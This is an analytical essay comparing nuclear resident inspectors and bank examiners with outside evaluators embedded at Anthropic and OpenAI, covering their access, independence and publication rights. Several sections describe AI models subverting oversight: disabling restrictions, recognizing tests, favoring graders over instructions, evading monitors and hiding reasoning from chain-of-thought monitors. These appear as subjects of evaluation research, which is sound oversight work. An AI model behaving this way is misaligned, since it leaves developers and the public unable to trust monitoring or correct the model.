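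If a problem is more than minor, the NRC rates how much it reduces the plant's margin of safety. Green means very low significance, and white, yellow and red mark increasingly serious findings. A finding above green generally brings extra inspections. For the worst cases, the NRC can order changes, suspend or revoke the license, or impose a fine, which in 2004 could reach $120,000 per violation per day. Regional managers oversee both the rating and any enforcement, so the resident inspector, who has to keep working alongside the plant's staff, doesn't set the penalty alone.

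The NRC rarely uses its strongest power, which is to order a plant to shut down. By 2004 it had used it on only one operating plant, according to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004). It ordered Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania to shut down in 1987 after inspectors learned that control room staff had been sleeping on duty.

### The corrosion at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered a pineapple-sized hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through cracked tubes and eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless steel lining, not designed to hold pressure, kept the water in. If the lining had given way and the backup systems had failed, the reactor core would probably have melted. The NRC preliminarily estimated that the plant could have run for another 2 to 13 months before the lining gave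 way.

The corrosion had gone unnoticed for at least four years while resident inspectors were stationed at the plant. Under the earlier calculation of how often periodic reviewers would overlap with a fault, the resident inspectors would have a 100% chance of being present, but they did not recognize the problem.

The resident inspectors had plenty of warning signs. Before mid-1998, unidentified leaks released about 0.06 gallons of cooling water a minute. After the plant repaired a faulty valve in 1999, the rate stayed between 0.15 and 0.25 gallons a minute. Boric acid built up so fast that staff cleaned the air coolers, which had rarely needed cleaning before, 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001. It also clogged the filters of the radiation monitors, which collected rust as well. In 2000, an employee of the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, said he had shown one of the residents photographs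 of rust-colored deposits on the lid. The resident did not remember them, but told GAO he would not have thought them significant at the time.

GAO blamed a lack of knowledge among inspectors, poor communication and a shortage of staff. The leak was well below the legal limit of one gallon a minute, and the resident inspectors assumed that the company would clean the lid before restarting the reactor. They told the regional office about some of the signs, but it sent no extra inspectors. The branch chief there later said he had not known about the leaking acid. A senior engineering post responsible for the plant was vacant for most of two long periods. The NRC also considered FirstEnergy a good performer, so it inspected the plant less. From 2000 it consistently rated the plant green and left minor problems, including small signs like these, out of its inspection reports.

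According to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*, only a few of the agency's staff knew of laboratory tests showing that boric acid could eat away about four inches of steel a year, even from a leak too small for a plant's instruments to measure. The task force concluded that the damage was preventable and blamed the NRC, the plant and the wider industry. The NRC had accepted the industry's view that plants would notice leaks in time, but had not checked several of the assumptions behind it.

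Staff at NRC headquarters started the work that led to the discovery. After a plant in South Carolina found dangerous cracks in 2001, the NRC asked the operators of similar reactors to inspect theirs by the end of the year. Resident inspectors at a single plant could not have made that comparison between plants. FirstEnergy asked for more time. The NRC had already drafted a shutdown order, but it let the company's reactor run until mid-February 2002. GAO found that the agency's risk estimate was flawed and too low, and that even this estimate exceeded the level the NRC normally accepted.

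The NRC objected that GAO had not acknowledged how heavily the agency must rely on plants for complete and accurate information. The objection had some basis. In a 2006 agreement with federal prosecutors, FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary paid $28 million and accepted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC while seeking the delay. But the resident inspectors had known for years about the clogged filters and repeated cleaning, and needed someone to tell them what these signs meant. An evaluator at an AI company could similarly come to treat a monitor that keeps failing as a routine nuisance.

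The NRC has recently cut back inspections, including some that support the residents. In March 2026 it voted for changes that, together with earlier and planned ones, reduce its routine inspection hours by 38%. The NRC justifies the cuts in its *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* by citing the industry's improved safety record and some inspections that used many hours but found little. The two residents at each plant will stay. But Morgan Lewis, a law firm that advises on nuclear regulation, reports in *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) that visiting teams checking how plants correct their own problems will come every three years instead of every two, with two people instead of four. These inspections had produced more findings than any others. The NRC will also document fewer findings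 of very low significance, and it may not need residents for the next generation of reactors.

### Examiners inside large banks

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, has stationed examiners at large banks since 1986, according to American Banker's *OCC Slow to Address Risks Posed by Large Banks*. By contrast, the examiners in Agarwal and colleagues' study visited banks only periodically. Charnock and colleagues trace on-site examination to federal law and note that some senior examiners must wait a year before accepting pay from a bank they supervised.

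After the 2008 financial crisis and later losses at large banks, Thomas Curry, the head of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), asked supervisors from Australia, Canada, Singapore and the International Monetary Fund to review the agency. They recommended moving examiners out of the banks and into shared OCC offices where practical (OCC, 2013). This was mainly so that examiners assigned to different banks could exchange information and compare how the banks handled the same risk, and so that scarce specialists could cover several banks.

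In its *Summary of Responses to Peer Review Recommendations* (2014), the OCC promised to rotate examiners between large banks every five years in cities with several. It also planned to keep fewer examiners on site and assign its top experts to risks across the industry, according to Compliance Week's *OCC Pushes Forward With New Approach to Bank Supervision*. In December 2017 its new head, Joseph Otting, halted the effort to move examiners out of the banks. Zacks Investment Research (2017) reports that he called it "not practical" because of the cost of separate offices and the time examiners would lose traveling. He pointed to rotation as evidence that the OCC took capture seriously. The reversal left open whether examiners based outside the banks would have been tougher.

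The Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervises several of the largest banking groups. In 2009 its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to find out what had gone wrong with its own supervision before the crisis. Beim wrote that a number of people thought supervisors had "paid excessive deference to banks". Some blamed this on the junior rank, limited experience and lack of confidence of the staff who dealt with the banks, according to CU Times' *Fed to Blame for 2008 Financial Crisis* (2014).

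Beim also blamed the New York Fed's own management. Common Dreams' *Inside the New York Fed* (2014), a reprint of an investigation by the news organization ProPublica, reports his account that managers sought consensus and weakened findings through layers of vetting, and that examiners were afraid to contradict them. One supervisor had told Beim, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Senior officials asked Beim to remove the quotation, but he refused.

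Beim's evidence was mostly interviews, so it shows what staff believed about the deference more than the harm it did. The Heritage Foundation's *Improving Financial Institution Supervision* objects that he treated capture as a management problem and neglected its causes. One possible cause is the New York Fed's structure, since its member banks own its stock and elect most of its directors. But his findings about management matter for any plan to put evaluators inside a company, because supervisors outside the bank are supposed to protect an examiner's independence, and here they may have softened the examiners' findings.

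Carmen Segarra made the same complaint. The New York Fed hired her in 2011 and assigned her to examine Goldman Sachs, where she concluded that the bank had no adequate firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. She said her superiors pressed her to change this finding and then dismissed her in 2012. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and in September 2014 ProPublica and the radio program *This American Life* published excerpts. *Regulatory Capture Old News for Community Banks* (2014), from the trade group ICBA, used the excerpts as evidence that supervisors favored large banks over the group's small members.

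The New York Fed rejected the allegations about its integrity and said it had fired Segarra only because of her performance. Goldman said it had long had a comprehensive approach to conflicts of interest. A federal judge had dismissed her lawsuit on legal grounds in April 2014, before the recordings came out. That November, Dudley told a Senate hearing that a bank supervisor was more like a fire warden than a police officer on the beat. The Federal Reserve Board also opened a review of whether examiners' dissenting views reached decision-makers.

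The recordings cover one team and come from someone in a dispute with her employer, so they can't show how common such pressure was. They show an examiner openly disagreeing with her superiors, which could happen without the bank taking part. Without the evidence about Goldman's policy, which supervisors normally keep confidential, an outsider can't tell whether her superiors blocked a sound finding, as Segarra maintained, or corrected a weak one, as the New York Fed maintained.

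American bank supervisors have narrowed their work since then, much as the NRC has. In October 2025 the OCC and the federal deposit insurer proposed that examiners generally reserve formal criticism for breaches of the law and practices likely to cause material financial harm. In November 2025 the Federal Reserve published principles for examiners that put material financial risks ahead of procedures and documentation. It also planned to cut its supervision division in Washington by about 30% by the end of 2026. Supporters expect examiners to spend less time on paperwork. But a higher threshold also keeps small signs of trouble off the record, which is how the NRC lost track of them at Davis-Besse.

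### The conditions that resident inspection depends on

Several features of these arrangements let reviewers stay close to a company without depending on it. AI evaluators have few of these features so far.

| Condition | Nuclear inspectors | Resident bank examiners | Embedded AI evaluators in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal right of entry | Federal regulation | Federal law | None; they enter under an agreement with the company |
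| Public employment | The NRC | The OCC or a Federal Reserve Bank | None; a private outside organization employs them |
| Rotation | At most ten years at a plant | Every five years at the OCC's large banks, under its 2014 plan | No common rule, and short stays so far |
| Graded penalties | Extra inspections, fines, orders, loss of license | Lower ratings, fines, orders | None of their own |
| Staff off site who check and compare | Regional offices and headquarters | Supervisors and specialist teams | The evaluator's home organization, which is usually small |

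An inspector's freedom to be blunt depends most on the legal right of entry. A plant manager who dislikes a resident inspector can complain to the NRC but can't end the inspections, whereas a company that hosts AI evaluators can decline to renew the agreement.

Government inspectors are protected from the company they inspect because it doesn't control their pay. The NRC raises most of its budget from fees on the companies it regulates, $546 million out of $626 million in 2004, but a plant can't switch to a more lenient inspector. Government inspectors are less protected from political pressure. The NRC made its recent cuts partly under an executive order to reduce "unnecessary burdens". The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (April 2026) accused the Trump administration of interfering with the agency. A government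 eager to lead in AI might put similar pressure on inspectors at AI companies.

Rotation is less urgent for AI evaluators, whose first stays inside developers lasted three weeks or less. They have more trouble learning what is normal there. The leak at Davis-Besse was within the limit but suspicious because it was several times the plant's usual rate. A visitor who came for three weeks in 2000 and checked only the limit would have had no reason to question it.

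Graded penalties allow a regulator to respond to a modest problem without shutting a plant down. An AI evaluator can recommend a repair or publish a criticism, but can't order the company to do anything or send in more inspectors. Plants are also legally required to give the NRC complete and accurate information, and in fiscal year 2003 it proposed fines against two of them for failing to do so. AI companies have no such legal duty to evaluators, so an evaluator has to get that promise into the contract.

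The safeguard AI evaluators are closest to having is off-site staff who check the on-site evaluators' work and compare companies. Evaluators' organizations could strengthen this without waiting for a new law. METR has examined internal models at four developers, so it can compare companies the way NRC headquarters compared reactors. The off-site staff would need enough access to the evidence to challenge the evaluators on site, and someone should record small anomalies so that a specialist can review them as a group. Based on the Beim report, evaluators should also be able to put disagreements with their own managers on record, so that nobody can quietly edit them out.

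In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited bank examiners as a precedent for the embedded evaluators he had committed the company to host. The comparison fits in some ways, since bank examiners work for long periods among confidential records at a few large companies and judge matters that no instrument can measure. Banks have also hosted examiners for decades, which weakens the objection that no company could protect its secrets with reviewers in the building.

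The comparison with bank examiners fits less well on authority. Amodei wants evaluators to verify that developers follow their stated safety practices, according to Charnock and colleagues. Bank examiners can also enforce rules that the bank did not write, and the bank can't send them away. Those powers don't guarantee a tough examiner, since Beim heard about excessive deference from supervisors who had them. An evaluator who needs Anthropic's consent to stay there has at least as much reason to defer.

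## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

Amodei promised to host evaluators modeled on bank examiners. Bank examiners have had legal backing for decades, but the evaluators started work at Anthropic under a contract in October 2026, after a few short trials earlier in the year.

In one trial, a METR employee spent three weeks testing how well Anthropic monitored its own AI agents. A METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research carried out a similar exercise at OpenAI, and METR published the results in October. Staff from both organizations also worked at OpenAI's offices to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. These visits lasted only days or weeks, so the visitors could not stay to see whether the company fixed the problems they found.

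### The commitments of September 2026

Amodei proposed a more lasting arrangement in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called on every frontier AI company to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would check whether the company kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Amodei wanted companies to slow down together, and a company has little reason to hold back if it cannot tell whether its rivals are doing the same. Evaluators inside each company could find out. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for the other companies.

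Altman made the same promise for OpenAI on September 12. That month, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also spoke in favor of embedding outside evaluators.

Companies including Anthropic then signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. This is a much weaker promise than Altman's, because a company could probably keep it by hiring a firm to read its documents for a week, without giving anyone a desk or a login. When OpenAI announced its agreements in November, it presented them as meeting the Accord.

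Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*, published on September 30, 2026, welcomed the commitments but warned that they "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on development decisions.

### METR's team at Anthropic

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. It said it wanted to close the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what it understands itself. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that six METR employees received company computers, a place to work, and access to internal tools and systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment team.

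Anthropic also encourages its employees to tell the METR team what they would tell a colleague who works on alignment risk. The laser builders whom Collins interviewed often missed crucial details because their hosts answered their questions but volunteered nothing. If Anthropic's employees follow this advice, the METR team may hear about problems it did not know to ask about.

Anthropic withholds a few kinds of information from outside evaluators, such as customer data, material protected by lawyer-client privilege, and the architecture (internal design) of its models. It excludes architecture because evaluators also work with other companies and could leak it by accident, and because it usually has little bearing on risk. When architecture is relevant to risk, Anthropic's staff can share it with explicit internal approval.

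The concern about leaks is reasonable. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. But a model's architecture can affect safety. A design that lets a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down would weaken every monitor that reads the chain of thought. Under Anthropic's rule, METR's team would need the company's approval to find out whether a new model had such a design.

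Anthropic also requires a barrier between the six evaluators and the rest of METR, including METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects. This protects Anthropic's secrets and may make employees more willing to talk, but it makes it harder for METR to draw comparisons like those NRC headquarters drew between reactors. METR's other staff also cannot carry out the periodic checks that Charnock and colleagues recommend if they may not see the evidence. METR could ask Anthropic to admit one or two reviewers who work outside the company but may read everything the team has read.

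春夏冬 reports that Anthropic has sorted its outside evaluators into three tiers. In the lowest tier, Anthropic decides what an evaluator needs for a narrow study and must approve anything the evaluator publishes. In the middle tier, evaluators see more and can publish without approval. Only METR's team is in the highest tier, which has employee-like access. Anthropic can still require redactions, and it removed most of the evidence behind the conclusions of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

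Anthropic hopes to have several organizations in the highest tier eventually, but the others are still at an early stage. SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report. For SecureBio's trial review of the equivalent section in the February report, Anthropic provided the unredacted text and 110 pages of extra material, and answered more than 70 questions over two months. Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio wider access after the current review. The company has also hired the consulting firm Accenture and is in early talks with Hugging Face.

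METR published one more review under the old terms on October 20, five days after the announcement. Its writers did not have the new access, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions. METR agreed that Anthropic's models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment as of July 15, but thought this was mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because the company's safeguards or alignment training worked. The unredacted report included examples of worrying behavior and of how the monitors had responded, which led METR to consider the monitors weaker, and two ways a model might sabotage safety research more dangerous, than the public version suggested.

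### OpenAI's four agreements

In November, OpenAI reached agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce, a nonprofit that studies the behavior of AI models. OpenAI chose alignment and safeguards during training and internal use as the subject of all the first assessments. Each organization has its own question and its own set of records, according to OpenAI's announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms of its agreement.

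| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six people, with ongoing access | Six people for four months | Two planned assessments, the second only preliminarily agreed | Six weeks from early December |
| Question | How high the risks are, what incidents have occurred and how safeguards work | Could models covertly work against their developers, and would anyone notice? | What misbehavior occurred in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including any that its tests and monitors missed? | How well do OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking? |
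| Access | Most tools and systems open to Anthropic's risk-assessment team | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, test results, records of training changes, and monitoring systems | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | A handful of models with their chains of thought, selected tests, many transcripts and safety case documents |
| Contact with staff | Employees encouraged to speak as they would to a colleague | Researchers who can explain the records | Not specified in the announcement | A contact person at OpenAI |

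The assessments complement one another. METR's team can choose its own priorities within the training run and follow up on whatever it finds, while Transluce examines the tests on which OpenAI bases its confidence. If Transluce finds that a test misses most deception, OpenAI will have to discount that test's results for every model. METR has also provisionally agreed to assess OpenAI's monitoring again.

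Goodfire's arrangement with OpenAI is different. Its researchers specialize in interpretability (studying the computations inside a model) and will use Goodfire's software to help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. The results are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable on its own. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI safer, but the public should not expect it to provide an independent judgment of the company.

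Transluce has published unusually clear terms for its work with OpenAI. OpenAI must approve each member of the team and can screen them for security, confidentiality or conflict-of-interest problems. Transluce can request more access during the work, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. It takes disagreements about access or redactions first to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee, though it may also go to the committee directly.

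Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers the cost of computing and provides devices and temporary workspace. Its published terms set no waiting period before its staff may join an AI company and no rules on when either side may end the pilot early. These omissions may not matter much in a six-week pilot, but they will matter more in the fuller assessment, with broader access, that both sides intend to begin in early 2027.

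### How Apollo examines four claims

Apollo Research's pilot is the clearest example of how an embedded assessment is meant to work. Apollo's staff start with four claims that a developer must be able to make to keep building more powerful models safely, and look for evidence that would confirm or refute each one. All four concern subversion, which Apollo defines as a model's attempts to undermine the methods its developers use to align or control it or its successors.

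Apollo can check the first claim, that training did not reward subversion, by comparing checkpoints, inspecting training data and reading OpenAI's records of what it changed when something went wrong. For example, if the evaluators found programming tasks in which a model scored higher when it disabled a restriction, they could test checkpoints from before and after the model trained on these tasks to see whether it had become more willing to disable restrictions elsewhere.

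Apollo Research must next establish whether strong tests can provoke a model into subversion. Models often recognize tests, so good behavior in one proves little by itself. Apollo has studied this problem with OpenAI, and they also found that as reinforcement learning progresses, models can increasingly favor what they think the grader wants over users' instructions or the stated preferences of OpenAI's leadership. With access to checkpoints, Apollo can run the same test at several stages of training and see whether misconduct disappeared because the model improved or because it learned to recognize the test.

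The third claim is that no model attempted subversion while OpenAI's staff were using it. The evidence is monitoring records and the behavior that monitors flagged. Apollo's fourth question is whether anyone would notice the reasoning behind an attempt, which depends on whether the model writes that reasoning down and whether the monitors recognize it.

A finding that no attempts occurred is reliable only if the monitors were likely to catch any attempts. Suppose a model made three attempts, and monitors had a 90% chance of catching each one independently. They would miss all three only one time in a thousand, so a clean record would be good evidence. If the chance of catching each attempt were 30%, they would miss all three about 34% of the time. In practice the misses would probably not be independent, because a model that found one way around a monitor could use it again. If the monitors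 always caught either all the attempts or none, a 30% chance of catching each one would mean missing all three 70% of the time. Apollo therefore needs good evidence of how likely the monitors are to catch attempts before it can say much about internal use.

Apollo plans two public reports. The first will cover training, and the second will cover tests, internal use and detection. Both will list any questions Apollo's staff could not assess.

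EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on December 4 that Apollo thought the terms of its pilot with OpenAI gave it too little access for an embedded assessment that people could trust. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI had limited the work to "one part of one model's training". Researchers at the organization Nightingale also thought Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive result.

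Because of its narrow scope, Apollo's report could reveal a problem in OpenAI's training but could not show that there were none. Finding even one part of training that rewarded subversion would refute the claim that training never did so. But if the part Apollo sees shows no such problem, the fault could be in any of the parts it does not see. If evaluators could inspect only one stage out of ten, and a single fault were equally likely to be in any of them, they would have a 10% chance of inspecting the stage with the fault.

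OpenAI said that Apollo would get models, training records, monitoring information, computing resources and help from staff. This is consistent with Meinke's account, because a company can share many kinds of records but only a small part of each. A public list of the training stages that Apollo may and may not inspect would show how much of the claim Apollo can test.

### Two standards for the agreements

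The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter published on September 18, 2026, lists five conditions that provide a way to compare the agreements. More than 100 people signed it, all in a personal capacity, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Some signatories, including the head of Transluce and a member of METR's staff, work for organizations that now have agreements with AI companies, so the letter partly reflects what evaluators want for themselves.

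The first condition is independence. Evaluators should control their own reports and disclose conflicts of interest. AI companies should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or pay them according to what they find. METR and Transluce take no payment, and nothing suggests that OpenAI or Anthropic governs any of the evaluators.

Accenture is a harder case because Anthropic pays it directly, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in the field their partnership covers. That almost certainly counts as significant business. Anthropic's definition of independence rules out evaluators who depend financially on the company they evaluate. Anthropic says the money should eventually come from a fund with several contributors or from a government, and that it pays Accenture itself because neither source exists yet. It is also discussing trials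 with METR and other nonprofits in which the evaluators use their own money. Accenture is large enough not to depend on one client, but the Gujarat trial showed that auditors can slant their reports in favor of clients who each provide only a small part of their income.

The signatories also want several organizations with different expertise, all free to say where they disagree. OpenAI has four organizations, but all of them started with alignment and safeguards, and none is examining the misuse of its models for biological weapons or cyberattacks. SecureBio covers biology for Anthropic, but so far it has worked from outside the company.

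The agreements do fairly well on openness. Evaluators should be able to describe their methods, access and terms of work, and to speak to the company's board without the company filtering what they say. Apollo can publicly explain the limits on its work, and Transluce can approach the Safety and Security Committee directly. Whether they can publish enough of the evidence is a separate question.

The fourth condition is protection from retaliation, including reasonable protection against lawsuits and funding that will continue after an unflattering report. METR nearly meets the funding requirement, with about $71 million in commitments raised in the six months to August. But neither Transluce's published terms nor the reported terms for METR include the promise not to sue that Charnock and colleagues recommend. Both protections would be of little use while a company can respond to criticism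 by letting an agreement expire, which breaks no promise in it.

Anthropic and OpenAI differ most in the access they give evaluators. The signatories ask for the same access as senior employees who carry out comparable risk assessments, except to sensitive data that belongs to customers and other third parties. They also want candid, one-on-one conversations with staff. Anthropic comes close, but it excludes model architecture, and the signatories' exceptions don't cover a company's own secrets. OpenAI falls much further short, and Transluce says its access to OpenAI "is not comparable to" that of an employee.

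In their paper on embedded assessment, Charnock and colleagues set a similar standard for access but consider duration more carefully. They prefer continuous assessment, which only METR's arrangement at Anthropic resembles. Apollo's four months and Transluce's six weeks are fixed periods. For periodic reviews, Charnock and colleagues recommend a flexible length. If OpenAI had agreed to that, Apollo's pilot might last longer than four months, or end early once it became clear that the limits on access made an answer impossible.

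They also recommend reviews after important events. OpenAI's first agreements start with a chosen date or training run, and do not provide for a new assessment if, for example, agents get new permissions. METR's continuing presence at Anthropic makes such reviews easier. EconoTimes reported in December that Anthropic had introduced a 14-day wait before its researchers may use a newly trained frontier model. If METR's team can examine the model during that wait, it could raise doubts before the model starts work on Anthropic's own systems.

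### Whether OpenAI has kept Altman's promise

Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised employee-like access, but the company's assessors do not have it. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI seems to be walking back this commitment, and notes that its announcement mentions the White House Accord but not Altman's statement two months earlier. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers considered the conditions unacceptable.

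Mowshowitz still welcomes the agreements. He considers the four organizations good choices and the investigations valuable, and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to do this. He hopes the pilots will lead to fuller access. Transluce's plan for a broader assessment in 2027 supports that hope, and OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase.

Starting small also lets OpenAI learn how to supervise visitors, and evaluators learn which records they need, before either side commits to more. The July break-in also gave OpenAI good reason to be careful about who could enter its systems. But Anthropic gave a team of six broad access about a month after promising it, so caution alone does not explain why OpenAI's terms are so much narrower. OpenAI could settle much of the dispute by setting a date for employee-like access, or by saying that Altman's promise no longer stands.

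Access alone is not enough. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests also matter, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Repeatable tests let other people check the evaluator as well as the company.

### Whether METR can be a check on Anthropic

Gyges wrote the sharpest criticism of Anthropic's plan in September, a month before the company announced the terms. Gyges thinks METR is too close to Anthropic, too small, and too easy to send away.

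METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center, Constellation, with staff of some of those companies. On this basis, Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw under the rules for financial auditors, because an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest. The same would apply if the accounting firm's managers had that kind of history with the client's managers.

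There are financial connections too. Coefficient Giving, a major funder of AI nonprofits, once funded the organization from which METR grew. Coefficient Giving's main donors are Anthropic investors, and its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges accepts that METR seems to have mostly cut this tie, but points to $10 million that METR received from a RAND Corporation program that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects the money was always meant for METR but admits to having no proof.

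METR also refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which Gyges says is worth millions of dollars. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* confirms that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have provided free usage, and that METR uses it for evaluations, research and engineering. Evaluators need a lot of usage, and the Hugging Face investigation alone took $400,000 in usage fees. Free usage for METR's other research is harder to defend, because a developer could withdraw it after a critical report, which gives METR an incentive to avoid criticism. METR could remove that incentive by accepting free usage only for assessing the company that provides it, and paying for the rest from donations.

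METR has not published an answer to Gyges's essay, but some of its policies are relevant to the argument. METR says that it tries to mitigate conflicts of interest and that each report discloses any that remain. It relies on donations, and has worked with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. The shortage of qualified evaluators that Charnock and colleagues describe is a good reason to let METR do the work, but it does not address the concern that METR's staff may favor their friends.

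METR's conduct is some evidence on the other side. In its October 20 review, METR contradicted Anthropic on a point that matters to the company by attributing the low risk mainly to the limits of Anthropic's models. METR also urged Anthropic to release four pieces of information that the company had kept private. A reviewer that only wanted to please would have written something milder. But METR has agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion every time, so its reviews don't show whether it would be as firm on a question that could delay a launch.

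A second evaluator with different ties would make such leniency easier to detect. Accenture has a commercial relationship with Anthropic, whereas METR's connections are mostly social, so the two are unlikely to be lenient with the company for the same reasons. Their agreement would be stronger evidence than either report alone, provided Accenture gets deep enough access to form its own view.

Gyges's objection about size is partly right. METR tells journalists that it has about 35 employees, while Anthropic employs thousands of people, and six evaluators cannot follow everything that happens there. The NRC manages with two resident inspectors at most plants, but reactors change slowly and regional offices support the inspectors. The METR team has less support, particularly because a barrier separates it from its colleagues. AI agents make up for some of the shortage because they can read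 far more transcripts than six people can, but they are less useful for attending meetings or noticing that an engineer is uneasy.

METR's size also limits how many companies it can cover. Its team at Anthropic includes about a sixth of its staff, and it has two assessments planned at OpenAI. If every frontier company kept Amodei's proposed commitment and chose METR, METR would have few people left to develop new tests. Recent funding will help it hire, but experienced evaluators are scarce.

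The last objection is that Anthropic can take away any power METR has. Bank supervisors work for the government and banks cannot opt out of supervision, whereas METR's staff know that Anthropic could ask them to leave. Gyges would have preferred Anthropic to sign a contract giving a professional auditor enforceable oversight powers. Gyges also accuses Amodei of making the comparison with bank supervisors to undermine real regulation, but the essay's evidence is about METR's ties, not Amodei's motives.

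Anthropic has since put the arrangement under a contract that gives METR the right to publish without the company's approval. Expelling METR would also be embarrassing after such public promises, and METR could publicize it. That deterrent works best while Anthropic wants to be seen as the most careful developer. It would be weakest if a rival were about to overtake Anthropic and METR had found a reason for the company to stop, which is when the public would most need an evaluator inside.

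## What embedded reviewers may publish and who must act on their findings

METR can publish what its team learns at Anthropic without the company's approval. But before publication, the company can still remove much of what the evaluators saw, and METR can't make anyone act on what is published.

### How a finding reaches the public

Suppose an embedded evaluator at OpenAI discovers that a monitor skipped part of a training run. The evaluator has the logs, a test in which the monitor missed staged misbehavior, and an engineer's remark that the team had known about the gap for a month.

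The company reads the evaluator's draft before it is published, so its staff can correct mistakes in the draft and repair the weakness before attackers hear of it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the principles OpenAI set for outside assessors in September include time to fix findings before publication. Until the repair is made, the public relies on a safeguard that doesn't work. Security researchers who find software flaws face the same problem, and many give the maker a fixed period, often 90 days, after which they publish even if the flaw remains. A similar limit would keep an AI developer from delaying publication indefinitely while it works on a repair.

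Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes from Apollo, OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request them simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo could therefore report that a monitor had a gap, while OpenAI removed the logs and the description of the test. The rule against hiding bad news is hard to enforce because one detail can be both confidential and embarrassing. A monitor's miss rate would help an attacker and also make the company look careless, and outsiders can't tell which concern prompted the request.

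Apollo can publish an OpenAI engineer's remark only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes the same fact independently. A company has some reason to want this rule, since an employee may be wrong or speak loosely. But when Apollo can't confirm the fact itself, the rule lets OpenAI decide whether readers learn what its staff said. Apollo's main protection is its right to disclose that OpenAI declined to attest.

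How much readers learn from a refusal depends on how often the company refuses. Suppose evaluators ask OpenAI to attest to 20 statements, of which 10 would damage it. If it refuses 8 of the damaging statements and 2 of the harmless ones, a refusal has an 80% chance of concerning a damaging statement. If it refuses all 20, the chance is 50%, and readers learn nothing new from a refusal. A company could therefore make its refusals uninformative by declining every request as a matter of policy. Evaluators could counter this by publishing how many attestations they requested and received.

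Asking for attestation may also reveal to management what an employee said, and perhaps who said it. After OpenAI dismissed them, Korbak and colleagues wrote that the company's communications had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". An evaluator who wants to protect a source would do better to use the conversation as a lead and look for the same fact in the records.

Apollo Research, METR and Transluce have all kept some right to describe the limits on their work. Apollo calls this "meta-transparency." Without such disclosure, readers couldn't tell an evaluator with little evidence from one whose evidence the company had removed.

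| Arrangement | What the company may remove | What the evaluators may disclose about removals | Further limit on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic made redactions, and whether findings depend significantly on them | Anthropic may remove even the evidence that matters most |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable | How redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them | Employee statements need attestation or independent proof |
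| Transluce at OpenAI | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Whether restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions | No results about models that only OpenAI uses |

Anthropic's redaction right is very broad, because nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public.

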